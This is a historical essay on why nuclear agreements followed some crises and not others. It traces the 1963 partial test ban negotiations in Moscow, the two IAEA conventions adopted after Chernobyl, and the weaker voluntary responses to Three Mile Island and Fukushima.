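The campaign for a test ban began with a different shock, the American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini atoll in March 1954. The explosion was almost twice as powerful as the equivalent of about 8 million tons of TNT that scientists had expected, and the radioactive fallout spread much further than they had predicted. The fallout gave radiation sickness to the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and to people on a nearby atoll. Worry about fallout then grew around the world, according to the Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty*, which reprints a State Department history. The UN General Assembly passed a dozen resolutions on testing, and the Soviet Union proposed a ban in May 1955 as part of a wider disarmament plan.

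Serious talks started in Geneva in 1958, after a conference of experts concluded that a network of monitoring stations could verify a complete test ban. Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States stopped testing that autumn and carried out no full-scale tests for nearly three years. But the talks soon stalled over inspections (Kimball and Boese, 2003, *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*). They collapsed in 1960, after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and stalled over inspections again when they resumed under Kennedy.

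The difficulty was technical as well as political. An explosion in the open air releases radioactive debris that other countries can detect from far away. A deep underground explosion mostly produces shock waves, which can look like those of an earthquake. Western governments argued that instruments could detect many of these shock waves but could not always identify their cause, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site.

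The Soviet government replied that foreign stations had recorded every nuclear test so far, including the underground ones, and that neither side had accused the other of cheating during the pause. This was weaker evidence than it sounded, because nobody could know how many tests the stations had missed, if any. The American delegate, Arthur Dean, said that even quite large explosions might go undetected in loose soil.

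Soviet leaders also suspected that inspectors would be spies. When American negotiators tried to reassure Khrushchev in 1963, he compared them to a cat promising to eat the mice and leave the bacon alone.

### The drafts of August 1962

On 27 August 1962, less than two months before the crisis, Britain and the United States presented two draft treaties in Geneva. Dean explained them the next day in a speech recorded in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Twenty-Fourth Meeting* (1962).

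The draft the two governments preferred would have banned all tests. It required an international commission with 15 members, a professional staff and several kinds of monitoring station. If the stations recorded an event that could not be identified, inspectors could visit the area, up to a fixed number of times a year. To address Soviet worries about spying, Dean offered to have the inspectors travel in Soviet planes with Soviet pilots, on routes the Soviet government chose, and accept limits on their cameras and binoculars. His British colleague, Joseph Godber, said that only "a double handful at most" of inspections a year now divided the two sides.

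The alternative was a partial ban, set out in *Draft treaty* (1962). It would have banned tests in the atmosphere, outer space and the sea but allowed them underground, provided that no radioactive debris crossed the testing state's borders. The treaty required no commission, monitoring network or inspections because each government trusted its own instruments to detect the banned tests. Dean also said that the treaty would reduce fallout and make it harder for other countries to develop nuclear weapons, since none of the existing nuclear powers had carried out its first test underground.

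Vasily Kuznetsov, the Soviet delegate, objected that the partial draft would leave states with an unlimited right to test underground. Godber answered that states already had that right and that the treaty would not strengthen it.

Even the partial ban predated the crisis. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), Britain and the United States had suggested a ban on atmospheric and underwater tests in April 1959. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, offered an atmospheric ban without inspections in September 1961, but the Soviet Union had just resumed testing and rejected it. The crisis therefore cannot have supplied the treaty's design, since the text was ready and the obstacle was Soviet consent.

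### From Cuba to Moscow

After the crisis, Khrushchev first moved towards a complete test ban, writing to Kennedy on 19 December 1962 that he would accept inspections. Kimball and Boese present this as a break with absolute opposition to inspections, but Godber had said in August that the Soviet Union had accepted them in principle until about a year earlier, so Khrushchev was partly returning to an old position. He offered two or three inspections a year. The United States wanted more, and the talks stalled again.

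In April 1963 Britain and the United States proposed sending senior envoys to Moscow, and Khrushchev agreed. Kennedy announced the mission on 10 June in a speech at American University in Washington and pledged that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. According to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, August 21*, he made the pledge partly because American officials expected the Soviet Union to begin another series of atmospheric tests soon, while the United States would not be ready for one until the summer of 1964.

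American officials expected little from the mission. At a meeting on 13 June, Defense Department officials wanted to concentrate on an agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. Averell Harriman, who would lead the American team, said that if the Soviets were going to refuse, the Americans should either stay at home or treat the trip as propaganda. Officials took the partial ban more seriously only after 2 July, when Khrushchev said in East Berlin that he would accept a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. He claimed the Soviet Union had proposed this before and that Western demands for inspections had prevented it.

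Khrushchev met Harriman and the British negotiator, Lord Hailsham, in Moscow on 15 July. He withdrew his offer of two or three inspections and said he would allow none. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the meeting, Harriman and Hailsham saw no point in arguing. They stated for the record that they would have preferred a complete ban, but agreed to negotiate a partial one.

### How the negotiators changed the draft

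Harriman had brought the Western draft of August 1962 with him. According to the editors' notes to Harriman's *Telegram From the Embassy in the United Kingdom* (1963), Hailsham had raised questions about the draft in London on 12 July, but Harriman insisted on presenting it to Khrushchev. The Soviets had their own draft, and on 16 July the delegations discussed the two texts article by article. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, accepted several Western provisions almost at once, including the rule on underground tests that spread debris across borders, the promise not to help other states test, and the ratification requirement.

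Harriman reported in *Telegram 186 from Moscow, July 17* that Gromyko objected to two articles. Article II would have permitted nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, such as digging canals, if all the original parties agreed. Article III would have let a state withdraw. Gromyko thought both would make the treaty look weaker to the public. Hailsham sympathised with him about withdrawal and said it was hard to talk about divorce when entering a marriage. But he pointed out that the Soviets had already reserved the right to reconsider if France kept testing, and that the Americans had similar concerns about China. He argued that it would be safer to write down the conditions for leaving.

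Harriman also needed the withdrawal article to get the treaty through the US Senate, which would have to approve it by a two-thirds majority. He told Gromyko that this might be impossible without such a clause. On 17 July he called the clause "absolutely essential" and said he believed the United States could give up the article on peaceful explosions in return, according to the State Department's *Telegram 184 from Moscow, July 17*. The Soviets eventually accepted the exchange.

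The table compares the main articles of the 1962 draft with the treaty.

| Subject | Western draft, August 1962 | Treaty, August 1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Where tests are banned | Atmosphere, outer space, under water, and underground if debris crosses a border | The same |
| Peaceful explosions | Allowed on certain conditions | Banned in the same places as weapons tests |
| Withdrawal | Allowed for listed reasons, after a request for a conference and 60 days' notice | Allowed if extraordinary events threaten a state's supreme interests, with three months' notice |
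| Amendments | Consent of the three original parties and two-thirds of the others | A majority of all parties, including the three original ones |

Harriman and Fisher explained in *Telegram 183 from Moscow, July 18* that the Americans wanted the treaty to be easier to amend so that they could later ask for permission to carry out peaceful explosions. They were giving up Article II for now but hoped to get some of it back.

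The drafting committee also had to rewrite the ban itself. The Soviet text covered only weapons tests, and Hailsham noticed that this would have left peaceful explosions legal, the opposite of what Gromyko had said he wanted. The committee therefore added "any other nuclear explosion". The US National Archives' *Test Ban Treaty* reproduces the final wording, which keeps that phrase and bans explosions in the atmosphere and "beyond its limits, including outer space". This wording avoided having to define where space begins, another problem Hailsham had raised.

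The added phrase caused some late anxiety in Washington because a ban on any nuclear explosion, read very literally, might forbid a country to use nuclear weapons in self-defence. Harriman could not find wording that removed the problem. In *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, Secretary of State Dean Rusk told him to mention informally to Gromyko that the treaty and self-defence were different subjects, and to make sure that Gromyko did not seriously disagree.

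Gromyko repeatedly tried to link the test ban to a non-aggression pact between the two military alliances, but Khrushchev did not insist on it. The negotiators initialled the treaty on 25 July, ten days after talks began. Foreign ministers signed it in Moscow on 5 August, and it entered into force on 10 October.

The negotiators needed only ten days in Moscow because their governments had spent years working out what they disagreed about and a short Western text already existed. The treaty left out the one environment in which inspections mattered, so the negotiators could agree without settling the inspection dispute. As the talks began, Kennedy (1963), in *The President's News Conference*, said he hoped to end testing at least where both sides agreed that "on-the-ground inspection is not required for reasonable security".

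### Why did Khrushchev accept a partial ban?

Western governments had been offering some kind of partial test ban since 1959, so the main change to explain is in the Soviet position. In Geneva in August 1962, Kuznetsov rejected most of what Khrushchev accepted in July 1963.

Fear of nuclear war after Cuba is the best-known explanation for the test ban. Kimball and Boese write that both superpowers wanted to ease tensions after the crisis, and Khrushchev sent his December letter about inspections less than two months after it. Kennedy's conciliatory speech of 10 June also impressed him. The day after the negotiators initialled the treaty, he told Harriman that it was the best statement by any president since Roosevelt, according to a State Department *Editorial Note*. But the talks stalled again within weeks of the letter, and he did not offer the partial ban until more than eight months after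 the crisis. Fear can more easily explain why he wanted some agreement with the United States than why he chose a partial test ban.

Public anger about fallout helps to explain why the treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, where they did the most visible harm. The preamble lists ending the contamination of the environment by radioactive substances as an aim. The problem was also getting worse, as the nuclear powers had carried out a record 178 tests in 1962. But people had been protesting about fallout since 1954, and it is hard to see why they would have succeeded in the summer of 1963 unless something else had changed.

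Harriman attributed the change to the Soviet Union's quarrel with China. On 18 July he cabled that Khrushchev's "first preoccupation" was his struggle with the Chinese for influence over the world communist movement. China was trying to build a nuclear weapon and would not sign a test ban treaty. If nearly every other country signed, China would look like the only one refusing to cooperate on an issue that mattered greatly to poorer nations. This explanation fits the timing better than fallout does, and it can account for Khrushchev's preference for a treaty that many countries could join without admitting inspectors. But Harriman said he was only "beginning to piece together a logical theory", and American telegrams contain what Soviet officials told Americans, which may differ from what Khrushchev told his colleagues. The explanation also overlaps with the first one, because China's leaders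 had attacked Khrushchev for backing down over Cuba.

Both governments may also have wanted to stop more countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. The State Department's memorandum shows that Rusk and Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, had recommended the partial ban to the Soviet ambassador partly on these grounds. According to the memorandum, this was the ban's major objective, although several officials at the June meeting doubted that it would work. Their doubts were reasonable, since France and China both refused to sign, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. Both governments may still have had this aim, which would have appealed to a Soviet leader who no longer trusted China.

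The crisis probably helped to restart the test ban negotiation and made both leaders readier to finish it. It did not provide the treaty's text, and the evidence that it caused Khrushchev's change of mind in July is fairly weak. The quarrel with China seems at least as important. Without the crisis, the three governments might still have reached a partial ban, though perhaps a year or two later. The crisis had a much stronger effect on the hotline, which had been a neglected proposal and became a signed agreement in under eight months.

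### Testing moves underground

Kennedy still needed the American military's backing to win over the Senate. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, grudgingly supported the treaty after he promised them an extensive programme of underground tests and more money for the weapons laboratories. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September 1963.

The treaty reduced fallout, which was its main purpose. Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States stopped testing in the open air, although France continued until 1974 and China until 1980. But Kimball and Boese write that the treaty did not slow the development of American or Soviet weapons. It "merely drove it underground", where testing continued for three more decades. Kuznetsov's objection of August 1962 had been accurate, though his own government then made full use of the right he had criticised.

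Everyone involved had described the partial ban as a first step towards a complete one, but it may have delayed the next step. Kimball and Boese argue that by removing the most visible and offensive part of the arms race, the treaty unexpectedly weakened public pressure for further agreements. In 1988, six countries proposed amending the 1963 treaty to cover underground tests too, and enough parties supported them to force a conference, which met in January 1991. But under the article that Gromyko had accepted on the second day in Moscow, any amendment needed the consent of all three original parties, and the United States made clear it would refuse. Governments did not complete a comprehensive test ban treaty until 1996, and it has still not entered into force.

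## Why did Chernobyl produce two conventions in five months?

When a reactor at the Chernobyl power station exploded on 26 April 1986, no worldwide treaty required a government to warn others of a nuclear accident. Exactly five months later governments adopted one, along with a second convention on emergency help. They acted this quickly mainly because experts had already written much of the content as voluntary guidelines, and because they postponed the most divisive subjects, including reactor safety.

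### From the explosion to entry into force

The Soviet government at first told other countries nothing. On 28 April staff at the Forsmark nuclear power station in Sweden detected radioactive contamination that had come from elsewhere, and Moscow acknowledged the accident that evening. Many Western governments were indignant at the delay of nearly three days, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents*.

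Proposals for treaties soon followed. Australia suggested one agreement on notification and another on assistance in early May. On 14 May the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, called for an international regime for the safe development of nuclear power, and the next day the Austrian chancellor proposed two conventions on the subjects Australia had chosen. The IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986) and its *Record of the Eighth Plenary Meeting* (1987) document the steps that led to adoption, the first three in this calendar:

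- **21 May 1986:** The IAEA's Board of Governors, its executive body, decided to convene government experts to draft both agreements.
- **21 July to 15 August:** Experts from 62 states met in Vienna and agreed on two texts by consensus.
- **26 September:** A special session of the agency's General Conference, to which all member states belong, adopted both texts by acclamation. Fifty countries signed them that day, including the United States and the Soviet Union.
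- **27 October:** The notification convention entered into force.
- **26 February 1987:** The assistance convention entered into force.

Each convention took effect thirty days after three states consented to it, and a state that did not need to ratify could consent by signature alone. According to the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), three states consented to the notification convention on the day it opened, so it took effect in October. States could also promise to apply the conventions provisionally, and most countries with nuclear power stations said they would observe the notification convention at once. The assistance convention probably took longer because many countries had to pass laws before they could join.

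Some delegates disliked the low threshold for entry into force. In the IAEA's *Record of the Sixth Plenary Meeting* (1987), the Philippine delegate said that three states were too few for an agency with 113 members, and that governments had not been able to study the texts thoroughly after about a month of drafting. Argentina's expert had called the small number a worrying indication of the interests behind the convention. The objection was reasonable, since a warning system that binds only a few states is of little use to the rest. But the clause let willing states begin without waiting for reluctant ones, and many others joined later. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* now lists 136 parties, four of them international organisations.

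### The guidelines of 1984 and 1985

The IAEA had paid more attention to nuclear emergencies since the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in the United States. In 1982, 44 of the 56 countries that answered an agency questionnaire said they might need outside help after a major radiation accident. The American expert at the 1986 drafting meeting recalled that his government had made a proposal on notification and assistance in 1981, but that other countries had not been ready to adopt conventions until Chernobyl.

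Before Chernobyl, states were ready to accept guidelines. A group of experts wrote the first set in April 1983, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published it as *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements in Connection with a Nuclear Accident* (1984). Another group met in May 1984 to write the IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985). Soviet experts took part in the second group and in an earlier one that had recommended producing the first set.

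Both documents were models for agreements that states might make with each other, and they created no obligations for a government until it concluded such an agreement. The assistance guidelines were also meant for use in emergencies, when the affected country and whoever was helping it could accept them immediately instead of negotiating over costs and lawsuits.

The agency's staff had also prepared working drafts of both conventions for the experts in 1986. The IAEA later published these drafts with the guidelines and the final texts. Australia's expert called the staff drafts "invaluable". Chile's expert said the final texts were more comprehensive than the drafts, so the experts did more than correct the wording. The table traces four subjects from the guidelines through the summer's negotiations to the notification convention.

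| Subject | Guidelines, 1985 | Drafts and proposals, summer 1986 | Convention, September 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When to warn | If a significant release might cross a border | Austria, Italy and Switzerland wanted to add any accident that made a state take emergency measures for its own population | If a significant release has crossed a border or may do so |
| Use of the information | Keep it confidential | An early clause would have limited its use to the convention's purposes, such as protecting health | Use it freely, unless the sender gives it in confidence |
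| Nuclear weapons | No specific provision | Seven states proposed covering every kind of nuclear accident; the draft of 13 August did not mention voluntary reports | States "may" report accidents that the convention does not cover |
| Joint emergency planning | Detailed advice, including exercises | Iran proposed mentioning advance planning as a subject for separate agreements | States may consider separate agreements, with no mention of planning |

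Much of the rest of the convention came from the guidelines with few changes. They had already recommended round-the-clock contact points and listed the facts a government should pass on, such as the nature of the accident, the characteristics of the release, the weather and radiation measurements. The convention added to the list the assumed or established cause and a forecast of how the release would behave.

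The 1985 guidelines already said that in certain cases a state "should" notify its neighbour "forthwith". The convention, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), kept "forthwith" but changed "should" to "shall". Parties now had to warn one another even if they had not negotiated separate agreements. Sweden's expert said that no earlier multilateral treaty had contained obligations of this type.

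The experts also widened the duty to notify to include more distant countries. The guidelines had been written with border areas in mind, and their practical test was whether a plant's emergency planning zone reached into a neighbouring state. Chernobyl was hundreds of kilometres from the nearest foreign border, so a Soviet official who applied that test could have concluded that there was nobody to warn. Under the convention, a state must notify the IAEA and every country that the accident may physically affect, however far away. This change is probably the accident's clearest contribution to the content of the text.

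On other points, making the rules binding also made them easier to avoid. The assistance guidelines advised letting either side take a dispute to arbitration if the states could not settle it by peaceful means of their own choosing. Both conventions allow arbitration or a case before the International Court of Justice after a year of failed consultations, but a state can declare on joining that it rejects one or both procedures. The assistance convention lets states opt out of its rules on immunity and liability in the same way. Experts could write firm recommendations in 1983 partly because no government would have to follow them.

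### What the conventions require

The notification convention requires a state to warn others in two steps. It must first report the accident, its nature, its time and, where appropriate, its exact location. It must then promptly send any information it has that would help other countries protect people, and keep that information up to date. The IAEA passes the first notice on to its members and to other countries at risk, and supplies the later details on request. Every party must name an office that can send and receive warnings at any hour, which gives many states a permanent channel for reporting incidents. The experts dropped the guidelines' advice to test the lines frequently.

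The assistance convention does not oblige any state to help. A state that receives a request must promptly decide whether it can assist and say on what terms. The requesting state keeps overall control of the operation within its territory, though the helpers' own leader directs them from day to day. Unless it has opted out, the requesting state must protect the helpers from arrest and taxation, deal with claims others bring against them, and compensate them if they are injured. It also pays for the help unless the assisting state waives the cost. The assisting state must consider the needs of developing countries and of countries without nuclear facilities when deciding whether to waive it.

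Argentina's expert complained that this resembled a commercial service contract, in which the victim of an accident paid for everything, including damage done by its rescuers. Luxembourg objected more sharply that a state could cause an accident, help a neighbour clean up, and then send it the bill. Luxembourg wanted the polluter to pay and did not sign the assistance convention when it opened. The objection was reasonable, but a rule on who should pay for nuclear damage would have reopened an argument that the Soviet Union, in particular, wanted to avoid.

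### Accidents involving nuclear weapons

Most governments wanted the notification convention to cover nuclear weapons. On 11 August Argentina, France, Greece, India, Iran, Japan and Spain proposed a text that would have applied to any nuclear accident with significant effects across a border. According to Australia's expert, two of the five nuclear-armed states represented in Vienna, one of them the United States, opposed covering weapons.

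The American expert argued that the convention should concentrate on reactors and the plants that make and process their fuel, because these posed the greatest risk to the public. He did not think weapons accidents were dangerous enough to need detailed rules, and he also mentioned national security. India's expert replied that if such accidents were as unlikely as people claimed, the nuclear powers would have almost nothing to report and so no reason to object. The Indian expert also said that states were being asked only to report an accident immediately, not to reveal how the weapons worked.

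Until the day before the final meeting, the American expert had instructions to oppose any reference to weapons, even an implied one. According to the IAEA record of 15 August, the chairman consulted the main opponents that morning and then proposed a separate article, which became article 3, saying that states "may" report accidents outside the scope of the main duty. The United States accepted, ending the deadlock, and its expert called the acceptance a major concession. Nuclear-armed governments could then promise in their own statements what they would not accept as a treaty obligation. By the time the General Conference adopted the convention, all five had pledged to disclose weapons accidents that seemed likely to affect a neighbouring country.

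Japan's expert hoped that states would treat article 3 as a legal obligation, but its wording, "may", does not create one. France's expert said that governments implicitly kept the right to withhold information if disclosing it might endanger their security. But the main duty covers "any nuclear reactor wherever located", including those operated by armed forces. Switzerland's expert said this was the first time a multilateral agreement of this kind had covered military nuclear facilities.

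### Would the duty have made Moscow speak sooner?

Reporters asked Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, what difference the notification convention might have made if it had been in force in April. He replied that "there is a difference between guidelines and an obligation". This is true, but a government can also fail to carry out an obligation.

Boris Shcherbina, who had led the Soviet commission of inquiry, told the Los Angeles Times and other media in Vienna that officials had been slow to disclose the accident because they had not understood its scale or realised that contamination would leave the country. If so, the convention might have changed little. Its duty to notify applies only if a release may reach another state and "could be of radiological safety significance" there. The government responsible for the accident judges both conditions first, and nobody defined the phrase.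 Italy's expert had objected to the double condition in August for that reason.

The proposal by Austria, Italy and Switzerland would have been much harder to evade. Soviet authorities evacuated Pripyat, the town next to the power station, on 27 April, a day before the Swedes detected anything. Under the proposal, that evacuation alone would have required a warning. Some experts said the proposal went beyond what the Board had asked them to draft, and it failed. The Dutch expert maintained that the final wording implicitly covered accidents serious enough to need a large emergency response outside the plant. But in September the Netherlands asked states to report such accidents voluntarily, which would hardly have been necessary if everyone had shared the expert's reading. The General Conference sent that request to the Board for later discussion.

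The convention would also have been of limited help to Sweden on 28 April. Article 6 requires a government to answer questions promptly, as far as is reasonably practicable, but only if it is already providing information about an accident. A country that finds unexplained radiation has a telephone number to call, but the article gives it no clear right to a reply.

A binding duty could still have helped inside the Soviet government. An official who wanted to warn other countries could have pointed to a treaty and to an office responsible for sending the warning, and silence would have been harder to excuse afterwards. The convention would probably have shortened the delay if officials knew the danger and were hesitating. It would have done much less if they did not understand what had happened, or if their superiors were determined to hide it. Blix called the text "the common denominator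 that was achievable today", which seems fair.

### Why the Soviet Union agreed

The Soviet position changed less than the image of a secretive government forced into the open suggests. Soviet experts had helped prepare both sets of guidelines years earlier. Gorbachev proposed an international safety regime less than three weeks after the explosion. In August, the Soviet expert presented the two conventions as the first steps toward it. At the end of that month, Soviet specialists gave more than 500 foreign experts an account of the accident that Blix described as very frank.

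The conventions also placed few burdens on the Soviet Union. They applied to future accidents, so the Soviet Union did not have to admit that it had broken a rule in April. They did not let foreign inspectors into Soviet power stations or require changes to the reactors. A government could mark the information it sent as confidential. Neither text dealt with compensation for nuclear damage, although Western European governments said that Chernobyl had cost them hundreds of millions of dollars, mostly in contaminated food. The Soviet Union refused to discuss paying them. It argued that their restrictions on food had been unnecessary and that there was no international legal mechanism for deciding who was liable.

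Moscow and many of its critics also shared an interest in preserving nuclear power. Gorbachev said that a world economy without it was impossible to imagine, and most of the IAEA's members also regarded it as essential. Italy's expert warned against continuing to develop nuclear energy without public support. A prompt agreement gave governments with reactors something to show frightened voters and neighbours. Countries without reactors, such as Luxembourg, which had a large foreign power station close to its border, wanted to be warned of accidents.

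These explanations rest largely on officials' public statements, which do not reveal what Soviet leaders said to each other. Gorbachev's arrival may also have mattered, since he was more open to foreign cooperation than his predecessors. But he had been in power for more than a year before the accident without any such convention, so his arrival alone does not explain the timing. According to the IAEA, Hungary's delegate said it was sad that the world had needed a major accident to reach even a preliminary consensus. The history of the guidelines supports his view, since governments kept them voluntary until the accident and then turned them into law. The Soviet Union had few reasons to resist a duty it had already helped to describe.

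### Reactor safety waits until 1994

The two conventions deal with what governments do after an accident has begun, but several delegations wanted rules to prevent accidents. Belgium had raised the need for common safety criteria with the European Community on 7 May, according to the IAEA. At the special session, Austria asked for binding safety standards for existing and future plants, with IAEA specialists to check compliance, and for a treaty on compensation. The conference adopted neither proposal and referred Austria's draft resolution to the Board.

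The agency had a large body of safety standards, and some countries had written them into national law, but they were only recommendations. Blix explained in the IAEA's *Record of the First Plenary Meeting* (1987) why making them binding would be difficult. Ships and aircraft from different countries share sea lanes and airspace, so everyone could see the need for common rules, but a power station stays in one state. Reactors also differ in design and location, so it is hard to write detailed rules that fit them all. Blix nevertheless thought governments should consider some basic mandatory rules, since Chernobyl had shown how far the effects of an accident could travel.

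Binding safety standards were also politically difficult. A duty to report an accident requires almost nothing of a government until one happens, but a binding standard might force it to rebuild or close a plant on which its electricity supply depends. The Philippine delegate, who favoured basic standards, acknowledged that such measures would infringe national sovereignty. Governments that planned to build more reactors also had reason to be wary of the standards Austria advocated. Austrian voters had rejected nuclear power in a 1978 referendum, and the country's foreign minister told the conference that safety rules would serve for a transition period that might lead every country to give up nuclear energy.

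The work on safety was also less advanced. The guidelines on notification and assistance could become treaty articles with modest changes, while the safety standards were technical documents for regulators and engineers. Someone still had to decide which principles every country could accept as law. After the accident, an advisory group of nuclear safety experts recommended that the agency set out such principles, and the group published a list of them in 1988. Governments did not agree to prepare a convention until 1991. By then the Cold War was over, and Western countries were increasingly worried about the remaining Soviet-designed reactors in Eastern Europe.

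States adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in June 1994. It covers civil nuclear power plants on land and requires each party to have an independent regulator, assess the safety of its plants and prepare for emergencies. If a plant cannot be made safe enough, the state should plan to close it as soon as practicable, but may consider its energy needs when setting the date. Parties report regularly on what they have done and question one another at review meetings. The convention is much closer to the basic rules Blix had in mind than to the inspections Austria wanted.

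The convention's conditions for entry into force were also far stricter than those of the 1986 conventions. It needed 22 ratifications, including 17 from states with at least one nuclear installation that had operated, so governments without reactors could not bring it into force by themselves. It took effect in October 1996, ten and a half years after the explosion.

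## Why do some disasters and near-misses produce no agreement?

Serious accidents also happened at nuclear power stations before Chernobyl, at Three Mile Island in 1979, and after it, at Fukushima in 2011. Some governments wanted new binding rules after each of these accidents, but both times they had to settle for voluntary ones.

### Three Mile Island and the treaty nobody needed yet

On 28 March 1979 a cooling failure, made worse by operators' mistakes, partly melted the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. About 140,000 people left the area voluntarily. Occupational Health & Safety's *Nuclear Compensation Convention Takes Effect* (2015) quotes the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as saying that the small releases of radiation had no detectable health effects.

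After the Three Mile Island accident, a US presidential commission under the mathematician John Kemeny prompted reforms in operator training and emergency planning, and the industry founded an institute to inspect its members' plants. Other governments sent observers and reviewed their own safety rules, according to The Option Space, an online newsletter. The IAEA created Operational Safety Review Teams in 1982, groups of foreign specialists who examine a power station at the host country's request. The first team went to the Kori plant in South Korea in August 1983. Follow-up visits to check on improvements became standard in 1989, and the agency had made 164 by September 2024, according to the IAEA's *History of OSART missions*.

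No treaty followed the Three Mile Island accident, although American officials found that an international framework was missing. The Option Space is right that the accident revealed failures that Americans could fix at home, but its other explanation for the lack of a treaty, that the accident "pointed to no missing international framework", is wrong. GAO's *International Response To Nuclear Power Reactor Safety Concerns* (1985), a report by the US Congress's audit office, describes what the officials had noticed. The technical staff at Three Mile Island had grown from 10 to almost 2,000 within two weeks, and specialists from Italy, Japan, Spain, Switzerland and Taiwan had joined the recovery work. Many countries could not assemble so many experts alone. Yet nobody had settled who would be liable if a foreign adviser's recommendation made things worse, whether local authorities could tax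 the helpers' equipment, or who would pay. The State Department also considered it an open legal question whether a country had any duty to tell others about an accident.

This work led the United States to propose a convention on emergency assistance in 1981. Some European governments doubted it was needed. As a compromise, the IAEA's board asked for a study, and 54 experts from 31 countries met in June 1982. They accepted the substance of the American position but recommended publishing it as guidance, because a convention might take too long. Other governments worried about open-ended liability, or thought a treaty would intrude on domestic matters such as reactor regulation. In May 1985, less than a year before the Chernobyl reactor exploded, the State Department told GAO that it saw "no prospect of an imminent change".

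The proposal failed because the accident had no foreign victims, so reluctant governments had no reason to reconsider, and because guidelines seemed good enough. No powerful bloc had fought the proposal.

The United States also hesitated when the benefits looked one-sided. In 1983 the IAEA began setting up a system for countries to report incidents at their reactors, and the Soviet Union agreed to take part. American officials held back because they doubted that the Soviets would supply anything useful in return for the results of costly American analysis. They had some reason for doubt, since Soviet representatives first reported a serious accident only in September 1983. It was a 1982 fire at a plant in Armenia that had disabled both the plant's power and its safety controls.

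### Fukushima: from "commit" to "encourage"

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and a tsunami cut off power and cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi power station in Japan. Three reactors melted down, and about 160,000 people fled or had to leave their homes. Unlike Three Mile Island, this was plainly a disaster, and it received worldwide news coverage. The IAEA called ministers to a special conference in June, where its director general, Yukiya Amano, said "business as usual" was not an option.

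His most ambitious idea was to make outside safety reviews compulsory. Early proposals called for the agency to inspect 10% of the world's roughly 440 reactors within three years, perhaps choosing them at random. Eco-Business' *UN nuclear safety proposals weakened* describes how successive drafts of an action plan diluted this idea. The agency first dropped the numerical target and the random selection. The next draft had countries "commit to periodically invite peer reviews", but by 29 August the agency was proposing only that they be "strongly encouraged to voluntarily host" them. It also deleted a sentence predicting that the plan would be a significant step forward.

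Diplomats told reporters that China, India, Pakistan and the United States had stressed the responsibility of national authorities, while France and others wanted stricter rules. AFP's *Post-Fukushima UN 'action plan' approved* (2011) reports that the American ambassador argued countries should first finish assessing their own plants. The board adopted the plan by consensus on 13 September. Switzerland called it a considerable step backwards from what many states had wanted in June. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Agency's Board Adopts Safety Plan* (2011) reports that Canada predicted people would see it as "a timid response". Australia, Germany, New Zealand and Singapore were also unhappy.

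Governments were asked for different things after Chernobyl and Fukushima, and this mattered more than the fading memories that one Western diplomat blamed. In 1986 they agreed on warnings and emergency help but put off binding safety standards and inspections. By 2011 the easier agreements already existed, so anyone who wanted new law had to ask for what governments had refused before. Fading memories may have contributed, but the board acted six months after Fukushima, and governments had needed five months to adopt the Chernobyl conventions.

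In December 2013 Switzerland tried again, proposing a new paragraph for the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety. It said that power stations must be designed and built to prevent accidents and, if one happened anyway, to avoid releases that would contaminate land for a long time. The trouble came from the last sentence, which said that "these objectives shall also be applied to existing plants" to identify safety improvements.

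More than half of the world's reactors were at least 30 years old. Bloomberg's *U.S. Said to Join Russia in Blocking Fukushima Safety Response* reported that the French state utility was spending about $13 billion on extra protection for 59 reactors, including bunkers for backup power, while American companies expected to spend about $3 billion on some 100 reactors, mostly on portable generators and reserve cooling. France was therefore spending roughly $220 million per reactor, compared with $30 million in the United States, where cheap natural gas was already putting financial pressure on nuclear operators. Other estimates put French spending per reactor closer to four or five times the American level. American officials also feared that the amendment would make their country look careless about safety.

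Russia, the largest exporter of reactors, also opposed the amendment. The two countries' envoys worked together on this even though the conflict in Ukraine had brought relations to their worst point since the Cold War. China and India, which had resisted outside reviews in 2011, gave the Swiss some support. They were mostly building new reactors, for which the upgrades cost less. Governments' positions seem to have depended more on how much they expected the upgrades to cost them than on any general view about sovereignty.

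At a review meeting in spring 2014, two-thirds of the parties voting agreed to call a diplomatic conference on Switzerland's proposal to amend the Convention on Nuclear Safety. The vote surprised the American delegation. But the countries preparing the conference decided to proceed by consensus, and its chairman, Rafael Grossi of Argentina, warned that a split would create two tiers of nuclear safety rules. On 9 February 2015 the parties unanimously adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety instead of amending the convention. The IAEA's *Diplomatic Conference to consider a Proposal by Switzerland to amend the Convention* (2015) includes the declaration's text.

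For new power stations, the declaration is at least as demanding as the Swiss text. For old ones, it calls for regular assessments and "reasonably practicable or achievable safety improvements", which leaves each government to decide what is reasonable. The principles are a political commitment meant to guide states "as appropriate", but the parties promised to report on how they were applying them and to question one another about it at later review meetings.

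Besides citing cost, opponents argued that national parliaments would have to ratify an amendment, which could delay the improvements it was meant to bring, as Nasralla (2015) reports in *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact*. The concern about delay was fair, but governments could have adopted the declaration immediately and the amendment as well.

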